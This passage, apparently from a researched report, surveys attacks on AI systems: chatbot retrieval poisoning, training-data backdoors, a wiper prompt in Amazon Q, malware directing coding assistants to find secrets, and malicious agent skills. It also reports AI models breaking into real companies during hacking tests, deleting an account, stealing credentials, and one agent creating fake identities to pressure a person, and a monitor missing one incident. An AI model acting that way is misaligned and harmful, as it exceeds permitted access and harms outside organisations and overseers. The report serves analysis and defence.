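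Neither study provides much evidence about training data. A chatbot that links to a page has normally just found it in a search. NewsGuard's summary of the audit refers to chatbots' "retrieved data", although Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) attributed the effect to training data. NewsGuard repeated its test in May 2025 and found that some chatbots no longer cited Pravda but still repeated the claims, with links to other Russian sources. A company can drop a list of sites from its search results in two months much more easily than it can retrain a model.

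### Later audits

In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, published *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025). The study tested four chatbots in five languages with questions about the war in Ukraine, on general subjects such as peace talks and Ukrainian refugees rather than on Pravda's stories. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited a source connected to the Russian state, but only two links in the whole set went to Pravda, the network that had caused the alarm.

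The wording of the question made a large difference here too. Russian state sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to questions that assumed a pro-Russian view, and 24% of answers to requests for evidence supporting such a view. An audit can therefore more than double its headline figure by requesting such evidence instead of asking neutral questions. Maristany de las Casas concluded that, without more access to data, nobody could tell whether grooming was happening on a large scale.

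In April 2026, NewsGuard found that Anthropic's Claude, until then the best performer in its audits, was citing Pravda. Marchl and colleagues report that the free version of Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in 3 of 20 answers to innocent and leading prompts. In one answer, it cited a Pravda site for the claim that 450 Ukrainian men a month died crossing a river to avoid the draft. NewsGuard calls the change a sharp increase, but 3 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 38%. When malign prompts are included, Claude gave 5 false answers out of 30, compared with 3 out of 45 in May 2025, and chance could easily explain that difference.

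Marc Faddoul, who runs the auditing organisation AI Forensics, suggested to NewsGuard that publicity about the Pravda network might have made the problem worse. Search engines rank a page partly by how many other pages link to it, so articles exposing the network could have moved its sites up in search results.

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) compared chatbots with ordinary search engines. In July, the US broadcaster worked with NewsGuard to test six chatbots on 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, asking each chatbot one neutral and one leading question about each narrative. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time, and they left a falsehood completely unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the plain links.

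The difference between NPR's three-quarters and the 48% from March 2025 is not good evidence that chatbots have improved, because NPR asked no malign questions and left out Pi and Perplexity. Google objected that NPR's questions were "rare" and did not represent normal use. That objection applies to all of these audits, which test how chatbots respond when somebody asks about a planted claim. Only the AI companies know how often people do that.

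NPR's test also shows that search matters. One narrative blamed Ukraine for damage to a monastery that Russia had shelled in June, a month before the test. The shelling was probably too recent for any of the models to have learned about it in training. NPR also found that Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful answers did. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that a working paper had similar results, with more errors on topics where there were many doubtful sources and few reliable ones.

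NewsGuard's general audits, which cover false news claims of every kind, fit the same explanation. The error rate rose from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, and Sadeghi attributed the rise to chatbots that had begun searching the web to answer questions they would previously have refused. The rate was still above 28% in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

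### The hot-dog test

In February 2026, as an experiment, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for his personal website. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that he had invented. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain recalled that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours; Claude did not repeat it.

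The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted the story under the heading *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) and added that all it takes is to create a website. Poisoned training data is very unlikely to be the explanation, because the planted content appeared in the chatbots' answers too quickly. A developer usually needs months to collect a new page, train a model on it, test the result and release it, whereas a web search can find the page within a day. The test therefore showed retrieval poisoning on live products.

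Two other details support this. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a rival page claiming the title, but it failed. Germain attributed this mainly to search ranking, because by then the BBC's article and several blog posts had also mentioned the South Dakota result. Less than four hours after Schneier's post went up, a reader pasted in an answer from the chatbot Grok. It correctly called the championship a hoax and named Schneier's blog among those that had covered it. If the reader copied the answer faithfully, Grok must have searched the web that morning.

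The subject was also an almost perfect data void. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* noted that Google showed little or no search activity for it, so one page had no competition. A false page about a well-known medicine would have to outrank thousands of others.

### Companies that plant pages

Lily Ray, a consultant on search rankings, had given Germain the tip and said that businesses were doing the same thing in earnest. Germain then found chatbots repeating health information from a company's fake study of its own product. On that evidence, retrieval poisoning has succeeded outside of tests, since a company planted false material for its own benefit and public chatbots repeated it. Germain did not report any harm to customers.

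More often, a company publishes a list of the best products in its field and puts its own first. Germain recalled a study in which ChatGPT cited such a list in roughly 44% of cases when asked for the best product of some kind. A list like this can reach anyone who asks a chatbot a relevant question, whereas the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found affect only people who click on them.

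Google has since extended its spam rules to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites research from Cornell Tech on why such attempts are hard to stop at the source. There is some evidence of progress, however. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reported in October that Google's summaries were citing these lists much less than before. Ray also found that 83% of the AI answers that did use a self-ranking list left out the company that wrote it. A chatbot can use facts from a page without repeating its conclusion, so counting citations overstates the influence of planted pages, as it did with Pravda.

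Reports from China describe a more organised business, but the evidence for it is weak. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China*, an AI-generated database entry from April 2026, describes a covert "industry chain" that puts false data and backdoors into large AI models. It mentions misinformation, disrupted markets and misleading recommendations to consumers. It does not identify a model, seller, customer or victim, and it gives no reason to think that the material entered through training. Misleading product recommendations could just as well come from pages a chatbot found in a search, as they do in the United States. A trade in planted content may well exist in China, but this entry provides no evidence of a backdoor and little indication of the trade's size.

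### The search for a confirmed case of poisoned training data

A web and news search on 6 December 2026 found no confirmed case of outsiders planting a backdoor or a deliberate bias in a commercial model through its training data, though it did find one claim of such a case. The search was brief and did not cover research papers systematically, so it could have missed a confirmed case.

In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) argued that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek would drop its safety rules on request because it had learned from Pliny's public collection of jailbreaks, texts that get models to ignore such rules. They inferred this from replies the model gave without internet access, and did not examine its training data. The explanation is plausible, since developers train on a great deal of public code and text. But Pliny had published the jailbreaks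 openly, and the article does not establish that anyone put them online to corrupt a future model. A developer who accidentally trains on hostile text has a safety problem, but has not necessarily been attacked. The security company Lakera nevertheless lists the case among the most striking poisoning incidents of 2025, and says that hidden prompts had given the model a backdoor.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who want to spoil the data that models learn from. The Pravda network may be trying to do the same. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia articles, which most developers train on, and raised the possibility that its claims could enter models that way. Pravda has so many pages that some have probably ended up in training sets, but nobody has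 shown that they changed any commercial model's answers when it is not searching the web.

### Why a real case would be hard to find

The lack of a confirmed case is not very reassuring, because nobody is in a good position to find one. Developers of commercial models rarely let outsiders see their training data. The 250-document study also suggests that an attacker might need to poison only a tiny fraction of that data, so even a developer with full access could miss the poisoned documents.

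A backdoor is harder to find than a false belief because the chatbot shows no suspicious behaviour until the trigger appears, as with the poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained. Even if a tester knew that the trigger was two common words in a row, from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 2.5 billion pairs to try, which would take almost 80 years at one pair a second. A real tester would not know the length of the trigger or what behaviour to look for.

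A tester looking for a deliberately planted bias can see odd answers but not their cause. A model might favour Moscow's account of an event because someone planted documents, because the ordinary web contains a lot of Russian state media, because of the developer's fine-tuning choices, or because the question suggested it. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared four openly available models, all built on the same base model but fine-tuned for different language communities, on ten disputed claims about the war. In Russian, the model intended for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least, and the one intended for Russian users rejected it most strongly. Anyone guessing from these answers which model had learned from Russian material would probably have chosen the wrong one.

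More access would settle some of these questions. For example, anyone who can turn off a chatbot's web search can ask about the invented Danish pilot with search on and off. If the false story disappears when search is off, the chatbot was retrieving it. If the story remains, the model either learned it or made it up. Someone with the training data could then look for the pilot's name and see which sites mentioned it and when. The developer could then train a copy of the model without those pages. If the copy no longer produced the story, the pages were the cause. Showing that this was an attack would still require evidence about who published the pages and why.

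An outsider can run the first of these tests on some products, and on any model whose developer has released it for download. Only the developer, or an auditor it gives access to, can run the others. Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to give auditors more access and to publish summary data on what people ask chatbots. That data would also help to answer Google's objection that people rarely ask the questions used in the audits.

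A few developers have begun checking their data for known propaganda. The developers of TildeOpen, an openly available language model, removed Pravda's sites from its training data, along with others under EU sanctions. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes this as the first such filter they knew of. A list of banned sites misses sites that nobody has identified yet, as well as copies posted elsewhere. Maristany de las Casas found ChatGPT citing an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that an Azerbaijani website had reposted.

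To find a backdoor, a developer could search the training data for rare phrases that repeatedly appear beside the same unusual instruction, or search its logs for prompts after which an agent behaved unusually. The first method would work poorly against the poison that worked best for Hu and colleagues, which looked like routine notes about a software project. The second works only after someone has used the backdoor. A developer that found a backdoor would still have to decide whether to disclose it.

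## Incident reports and incident databases

The public record of attacks on AI agents contains only those that someone noticed and chose to report. For a few cases from 2025 and 2026, it includes a technical account from the affected company and an outside count of the damage. These accounts reveal what laboratory tests cannot, including how the attackers got in and how much the AI component contributed.

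### A wiping command in Amazon's coding assistant

Amazon Q is an AI coding assistant available as an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025, a hacker planted a prompt in the extension's source code, and Amazon sent it to users in an official update. The prompt told the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources until the system was in a "near-factory state", according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The hacker told 404 Media they wanted to expose Amazon's AI "security theater".

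The hacker claimed that he or she proposed an ordinary change to the Amazon Q extension's public code on 13 July and received administrator credentials in response. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) gives 17 July as the release date of the altered version. Fortune (2025) reported that this version passed Amazon's checks and stayed available for two days.

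AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, attributes the incident to an access token with more permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to add code to the project, and the release process included that code automatically. AWS found that the code changed nothing on customers' systems because a syntax error stopped it from running. AWS has an interest in playing down the damage, but 404 Media, which had spoken to the hacker, also rated the risk of wiped computers as low.

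The attacker therefore compromised Amazon's supply chain but did not turn an agent against its user. Even without the syntax error, the attack would have worked only if the model had followed the prompt, and nobody found out whether it would have.

Researchers attacked the same product through its model. AWS's October bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), acknowledges their blog posts, which describe hiding instructions in a file. If a user's chat session led the agent to open that file, the agent could run certain commands without asking for approval. The hacker in July did not need this technique, because the hacker had a token that could change the product itself, and such a change reaches every user who installs the update.

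### The Nx attack

A month later, attackers tried to use AI assistants that their victims had already installed. Nx is a free tool for building software, with about six million installations a week. On 26 August 2025, the attackers published malicious versions of it on npm, the registry from which programmers download JavaScript packages. In *S1ngularity*, the project's own account of the attack, Strumpflohner explains how they got in.

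Nx used an automated script to check the titles of proposed code changes. The script inserted each title into a command without cleaning it first, so when attackers submitted a change with commands in its title, Nx's system ran them. This flaw is close to SQL injection, which programmers know how to prevent. The script had full access to the project because Nx had kept a default setting that GitHub had replaced for new projects in 2023. With that access, the attackers stole the token that Nx used to publish its packages and released malicious versions, which stayed online for four hours.

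Once a programmer installed one, the malware searched the computer for passwords and keys and copied them to a public page on GitHub. It also instructed any coding assistants it found, such as Claude and Gemini, to list places where secrets might be.

GitGuardian (2025), which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, could measure the damage because its monitoring keeps a record of files that GitHub later deletes. It found 2,349 different secrets from 1,079 infected systems, and about half still worked when it checked them. On 28 August, the attackers used stolen GitHub credentials to make 10,767 private code repositories public. About a fifth of these repositories contained secrets, 82,901 in total. The harm was considerable, and it is documented by a count from someone other than the victim or the attacker.

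The coding assistants contributed little. The malware tried to use them on 366 systems, and on 95 of these (26%) the assistant wrote the inventory. Those 95 were about 9% of all the infected systems, and the malware was also searching the same computers by ordinary means. GitGuardian does not identify any secret that leaked only because an assistant had found it.

GitGuardian attributes many of the failures to refusals, since some assistants replied that they would not run commands that looked like credential theft. Other attempts may have failed for reasons such as an expired login, so 26% is only a rough guide to how often the models complied. It is one of very few success rates from real attacks, and it is higher than most of the rates for the better models in the contests that Dziemian and colleagues described. The comparison is loose, because the malware was already running on the victim's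 computer and could give the assistant instructions directly.

### Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own computers. Users can extend it with skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. A skill is a package of written instructions and sometimes code. Unit 42 points out that a skill has the same authority as the agent, so whoever wrote the skill can use the agent's access to files, passwords and accounts.

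The first malicious skills appeared on ClawHub between 27 and 29 January 2026, according to Secure Blink. Within days, Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills on the marketplace and found 341 malicious ones, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. All but six belonged to a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. These skills were disguised as useful tools, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker, that needed another program to work. That program, Atomic Stealer, steals data from Macs.

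Later counts vary widely. *SkillGate* (2026) cites 1,184 malicious packages from the same campaign, and *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites more than 800, each supposedly about a fifth of the marketplace. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) found 627 malicious skills in a much larger collection from ClawHub. *SKILLLITE* also cites a study by Liu and colleagues that searched several marketplaces and confirmed only 157.

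| Count | Malicious skills | Skills in the collection | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 341 | 2,857 | 12% |
| Figure in SKILLLITE | Over 800 | About 4,000 (implied) | About 20% |
| Figure in SkillGate | 1,184 | About 5,900 (implied) | About 20% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 627 | 66,157 | 0.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 157 | 98,380 | 0.2% |

Most of these figures could be right for their time and method. The marketplace grew quickly, so a similar number of malicious skills became a much smaller share of the total. Liu's team also counted a skill as malicious only if its behaviour confirmed it. A headline figure of "20% of skills" applies to a few weeks in early 2026, when the marketplace was small and a campaign was flooding it with malicious skills.

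The number of malicious skills is also a poor measure of the number of criminals. *From Instructions to Exploits* reports that two publisher accounts were responsible for 552 of the 627 malicious skills (88%). All 552 had disappeared from the marketplace by 15 July 2026.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86% used a fake prerequisite like ClawHavoc's. It classes most of the sample as ordinary supply-chain abuse in a new setting. The agent either carried out an installation step or passed it on to the user, who might have been more suspicious of the same step on a stranger's website. None of these counts includes victims, so they are evidence only of attempted attacks.

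### Add-ons that misused the agent itself

ClawHub responded to the first wave by scanning new skills for malware. Unit 42 then looked for skills that had got past the scanners and found five between February and May 2026. Two delivered programs that steal data from Macs. A third hid its malware in a file with 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files.

The other two contained no malware in the usual sense. One, called money-radar, offered to compare banks, brokerages and cryptocurrency exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any question, the agent had to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server and use its links, which earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time, so the advice could change without the user installing anything new. The effect is similar to the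 "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found, but a skill gives its publisher more lasting control.

The second, letssendit, instructed agents to pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet to launch a new token. The operator bought the token at the lowest price before giving any to the agents, and could then sell at a profit to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

These two schemes relied on what the agent told its user or did with its user's money, rather than on stolen credentials or unpatched software. That makes them much closer to the attacks that researchers had warned about. But there is little evidence of harm. Unit 42 analysed the instructions and says that their creators used them for financial gain, but it does not report how many people installed either skill, how much the agents paid or what the operators earned. Unit 42's parent company also sells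 a product from Koi, the firm that made the first count of malicious skills.

OpenClaw's operators deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them, but criminals can easily make more. A pair of skills from May 2026 followed the ClawHavoc pattern almost exactly but used a new server and a different data-stealing program. The criminals' tools that Underhill described could, once finished, make prompt injections just as easy to reuse, because people who cannot write a good one could copy one that works.

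### Break-ins during safety tests

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their own models had broken into the systems of real organisations, with no outside attacker involved. Developers regularly test how well a new model can hack, often with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. They switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the model's full ability.

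OpenAI made the first disclosure, on 21 July. Its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. A second search found a fourth incident.

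A company called Irregular had built all four exercises. In the instructions, Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Anthropic's alignment assessment of September 2026 describes what each model did.

| Model | How it got in | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Password in a file on a machine it could reach | Collected more credentials, changed settings and read one person's information | It used up its allowance of text |
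| Claude Opus 4.7 | Weaknesses in the web application of a company with almost the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded user data and deleted an account | It lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software | Stole a security company's credentials and entered its database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Credentials on an exposed page, and SQL injection | Entered one company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets | It stopped after concluding that the target was real |

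The harm was limited. For example, 15 outside systems installed the package from Claude Mythos 5, but Anthropic later concluded that all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them. One company's scanner still leaked credentials, which the model then used.

On 6 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service during a test by Irregular (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, Associated Press). Meta was still investigating and promised a fuller report. Ortutay also described incidents at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given models internet access. In one incident, an agent created fake online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code.

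Google confirmed its case on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it. Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords until one worked in one case, and used credentials from public code repositories in the other two. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified the developers in late July, so Google had known for about seven weeks before confirming the case. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) notes that Google has not named the companies or the version of Gemini.

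These cases do not fit the six stages of confirmation, which assume an attacker. They show what capable agents can do to poorly protected systems when nobody intends it. The agents mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as guessable passwords and exposed credentials. The models were running without their usual safeguards and under instructions to hack something, so the rate of one in 23,500 cannot be used to estimate how often such cases occur in ordinary use.

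The incidents also provide some evidence of how often victims notice an intrusion. When Anthropic published its first account, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything. The sample is tiny, but such evidence is rare because researchers studying unreported attacks usually cannot contact victims who are unaware of them.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

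In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what its developers intend. It reasoned that the models had been told they were in a simulation and believed it. In September it withdrew this explanation, admitting it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

Anthropic found evidence that Claude Mythos 5 was interpreting its surroundings in a biased way. The company showed separate copies of the model each response the original had received from the outside systems, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies classified 79% of these responses as signs of a real system, but during the incident the original model's written reasoning had clearly acknowledged such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

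The company also edited what the model had just seen at points in the record, then restarted it from there. When realistic details were added just before the model committed to its plan, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from 11% to 88%. The model kept taking actions outside the exercise at about the same rate, roughly 45%. It gave up the original route to uploading the package only when a message stated outright that it had reached a live computer on the public internet.

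Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. Extra evidence that the company existed made no difference, and the model continued to engage with the company's systems in about two thirds of reruns. When Anthropic added a banner saying that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23%, and the remaining engagement was mostly harmless reading of pages. An explicit instruction brought the rate to zero.

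An early incident report can thus describe events accurately but get their cause wrong, even when the company has every record and wants to explain what happened. Google told reporters that its incidents caused no damage and that it did not consider them misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google may be right, and it said that Gemini stopped each time it realised the company was real. But Anthropic held a similar view until it ran these experiments, and outsiders cannot repeat them on Google's model because Google has not named the model or published the records. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to its transcripts and staff.

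The number of incidents found also depended on how thoroughly Anthropic searched. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that before July, the company had generally run automated reviews after the fact on only a sample of test transcripts. Its July search missed one set of transcripts, containing the January incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using simple signs of internet access to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

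That result is fairly reassuring about Anthropic's tests, since the method detected every case already known. It is less reassuring about monitoring in general, because a newer monitor that Anthropic tried, which reads a model's reasoning, missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

### How incident databases collect and label cases

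Several public databases collect scattered reports like these so that researchers can count them. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an association of mostly wealthy countries.

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a link to a public report, usually a news article, about an event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Editors decide whether to accept the report and group all reports of the same event under one number. The entries record what the reports allege, and the editors do not investigate the events independently.

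The OECD's monitor is largely automated. It collects news articles, groups those on the same subject and uses AI to summarize and label them. It labels an event an "incident" if harm occurred and a "hazard" if harm could plausibly have occurred. Other articles can be labeled complementary information or unrelated. The monitor displays the reasons for each label, which makes its mistakes unusually easy to examine. It also includes a warning that its entries should not be treated as the OECD's official views.

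One OECD entry, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype*, concerns PromptLock, a university research project on malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. According to the summary, nobody had deployed it maliciously, and the monitor labels the entry a hazard. This is reasonable under the OECD's definitions, but the same database contains real attacks, so anyone who counts all the entries without separating hazards from incidents will include this proof of concept.

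The labels on the individual articles are less consistent. Of the five articles in the entry, the monitor labels three as hazards and two as incidents. Its explanation for one incident label is that the ransomware "directly leads to harm by encrypting or locking users' data", although the project had no victims. The other article labeled as an incident appears to discuss ransomware more broadly, and the monitor's explanation refers to attacks that have already caused harm. A researcher who counted article labels instead of entries would wrongly count two incidents.

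Another entry, the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, wrongly classifies an attempt as a harm. It covers Microsoft's discovery of links that plant instructions in an assistant's memory. The monitor labels this an incident because Microsoft had "tracked actual attempts" and identified organisations behind them. That evidence supports only "attempted in the wild" on the six-stage scale. The summary also puts the number of companies at more than 50, but Microsoft found 50 different prompts from 31 companies.

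An entry can also be based on a security company's statistics. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) draws on a GitGuardian report that code written with AI help leaked secrets at twice the rate of code written by people alone. The summary also gives a total of nearly 29 million exposed secrets in 2025, but doesn't show how many came from AI-assisted code. It identifies no particular event, attacker or victim, yet the entry would add one to a count of incidents, just as a specific event like the Nx attack would.

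Human editors can avoid some of these errors, but they also have difficulty deciding what kind of attack a case represents. In the Amazon Q case, an attacker used a token with excessive permissions to plant a hostile prompt. An editor could file that case, or the Nx case, under either prompt injection or supply-chain attacks. This may partly explain why Lambros and Wilson found prompt injection much lower in a ranking based on incident records than in one based on practitioners' opinions.

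### Which harms reach a database

A case normally enters either database only after somebody has noticed it, told someone else and interested a journalist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fraudulent websites trick agents into paying $3 on behalf of 10,000 people. If 5% of the victims notice, 2% of those complain publicly and a journalist covers one complaint in 100, the expected number of articles is

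10,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.1

A single break-in by a famous company's model would probably produce dozens of articles, even if it harmed nobody. Grouping those articles into one entry corrects for the repetition but doesn't add the incidents that no article covered.

The Amazon Q case was likely to be reported because it involved a well-known company, an alarming command and a hacker who wanted publicity and contacted a journalist. An attacker who wanted to use the same access for theft would have kept quiet. The commissions that money-radar collected were less likely to be reported, since the user loses little or nothing directly and may never learn that the advice was biased.

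News coverage also distorts the timing of incidents. Anthropic's earliest known case happened in January 2026 and Google's in May, but the public learned of them in September, eight and four months later. OpenAI's disclosure had led other companies to look through old records, and reporters then asked about the companies that had not disclosed anything. A chart based on publication dates would therefore wrongly show AI models suddenly starting to break into companies between July and September.

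One well-documented database entry is enough to show that a kind of harm can happen, and the linked reports let readers check the details. Counts and trends are much harder to interpret because they reflect changes in detection, disclosure and public interest as well as in the number of events.

### From demonstration to documented harm

The available dates give only a rough idea of how quickly attackers take up published research. *Not what you've signed up for* described prompt injection through web pages in February 2023. Khodayari's team found that many of the instructions in its collection were already online around October 2024, so the first attempt came at most 20 months after the paper. The first known attempt to use the method for fraud came later, in an advertisement for "military glasses" that Unit 42 reported in December 2025.

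"By" in the table below means that the attempt happened on or before that date. Blank cells mean that there is no confirmed case or, in the first column of dates, no clear first demonstration. Some of those demonstrations may well exist. Retrieval poisoning, for instance, grew out of search-engine manipulation tricks much older than chatbots, so its start date depends largely on how it is defined. The attempt in that row is the company's fake study of its own product, which Germain found chatbots repeating.

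The only documented harm is from the Nx attack, in which the attackers succeeded by stealing a publishing token and the coding assistants played a minor role. No attempt at either kind of training-data attack has been confirmed, though few people outside the AI companies could find one. The table omits the test incidents because nobody was attacking the AI systems involved. It also omits the ShadowRay attacks on servers that run AI workloads, because they exploited the software around the models.

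| Threat | First published demonstration | First attempt in the wild | First documented harm | Months from demonstration to attempt | Months from attempt to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection on web pages, for any purpose | February 2023 | By October 2024 | | 20 at most | |
| Indirect prompt injection on web pages, for fraud | February 2023 | By December 2025 | | 34 at most | |
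| Poisoning of a dataset gathered from the web | February 2023 | | | | |
| Backdoor planted in a language model's pretraining data | October 2024 | | | | |
| Retrieval poisoning of public chatbots | | By February 2026 | | | |
| Hostile prompt in an official coding extension | | July 2025 | | | |
| Malware that uses the victim's coding assistants | | August 2025 | August 2025, mostly by other means | | Less than 1 |
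| Malicious add-ons for agents | | January 2026 | | | |

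## How vendors disclose and patch AI vulnerabilities

A researcher who finds a flaw in a product usually tells the vendor before anyone else. The vendor's response largely determines whether the flaw gets fixed, whether it enters the public databases, and what customers learn about it.

### From private report to public record

Software companies and researchers follow a procedure called coordinated disclosure. The researcher privately sends the vendor a description of the flaw and the steps for reproducing it. The vendor's security team tries those steps, judges how serious the problem is and decides whether it counts as a vulnerability. If it does, engineers release a fix, the flaw gets a CVE number, and both sides publish their accounts. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI is changing the search for software flaws, notes that the researcher commonly gives the vendor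 90 days before the details become public.

Vendors often need most of the time that disclosure programmes allow, or more. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure programme that gives vendors 120 days. For flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was 96 to 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

The vendor may also control the public record. Microsoft, for example, can assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own products. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) quotes the rule that companies with this power "should" publish a flaw if it could cause significant harm or if anyone else needs to act on it. The vendor is usually the first to judge how much harm a flaw could cause.

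### Why AI flaws fit the procedure badly

A language model can respond differently each time it reads the same text, which makes vulnerability reports hard to check. If an attack works 5% of the time, an engineer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it work, and may close the report as impossible to reproduce. Fixes are hard to test for the same reason. If the attack fails 100 times in a row after a patch, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is high for an agent that reads millions of emails.

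Engineers also can't repair a model the way they repair ordinary software, where they can often find the faulty line and change it. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can identify the few that make it follow instructions in a hostile email. Further training and filters only make the attack less likely to work. Engineers can still patch the ordinary software around the model, for instance by preventing an assistant from sending data to unfamiliar web addresses.

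Many AI products run on another company's model, so it may be unclear which company is responsible for a flaw. A researcher who tricks a shop's AI assistant may have found a weakness in the shop's software, the underlying model or both, and the shop may not say which model it uses.

Most AI products are cloud services, which the vendor can fix without anyone noticing. Lbath and colleagues cite research showing that a patch for installed software can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that a cloud fix reaches every user at once and usually requires nothing from them. This is much safer for customers, but it removes the vendor's main practical reason to tell them about the flaw. Microsoft acknowledges that cloud providers used to disclose flaws they had fixed only if customers had to act. Data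 Center Knowledge's *Microsoft: We Don't Want to Zero-Day Our Customers* says that the head of the security company Tenable accused Microsoft of "silently" patching a cloud flaw that Tenable had reported.

In June 2024, Microsoft announced that it would issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws even when customers had nothing to install. It has since applied this policy to its AI assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw in *CVE-2026-42824*, which could leak information from Copilot, and said it was publishing the CVE "to provide further transparency". *CVE-2026-26129* describes another Copilot flaw that required no action from customers. A rise in the number of CVEs for AI products may therefore reflect greater openness as well as more flaws.

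### What vendors agree to look at

Many companies publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which explains how to report a flaw and which kinds the company will consider. A bug bounty programme also pays for accepted reports. For *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods collected the policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. The companies, which they found through the market research firm Gartner, include developers of the best-known models and makers of chatbots, coding assistants and data-analysis tools.

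The researchers found no way to report a flaw at 96 of the companies (36%). About 40% offered bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the other 8% gave only a contact address or similar channel. AI flaws were mentioned by 48 companies (18%). Among model developers, 48% mentioned AI flaws and 8% had no reporting channel. At the other extreme, 68% of companies that sell data-science platforms had no channel, although those products may be harder for outsiders to reach and attack.

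The policies that mention AI treat some kinds of flaws very differently from others. The table shows how many times they accept or exclude some of the main kinds. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Copying a model | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
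| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

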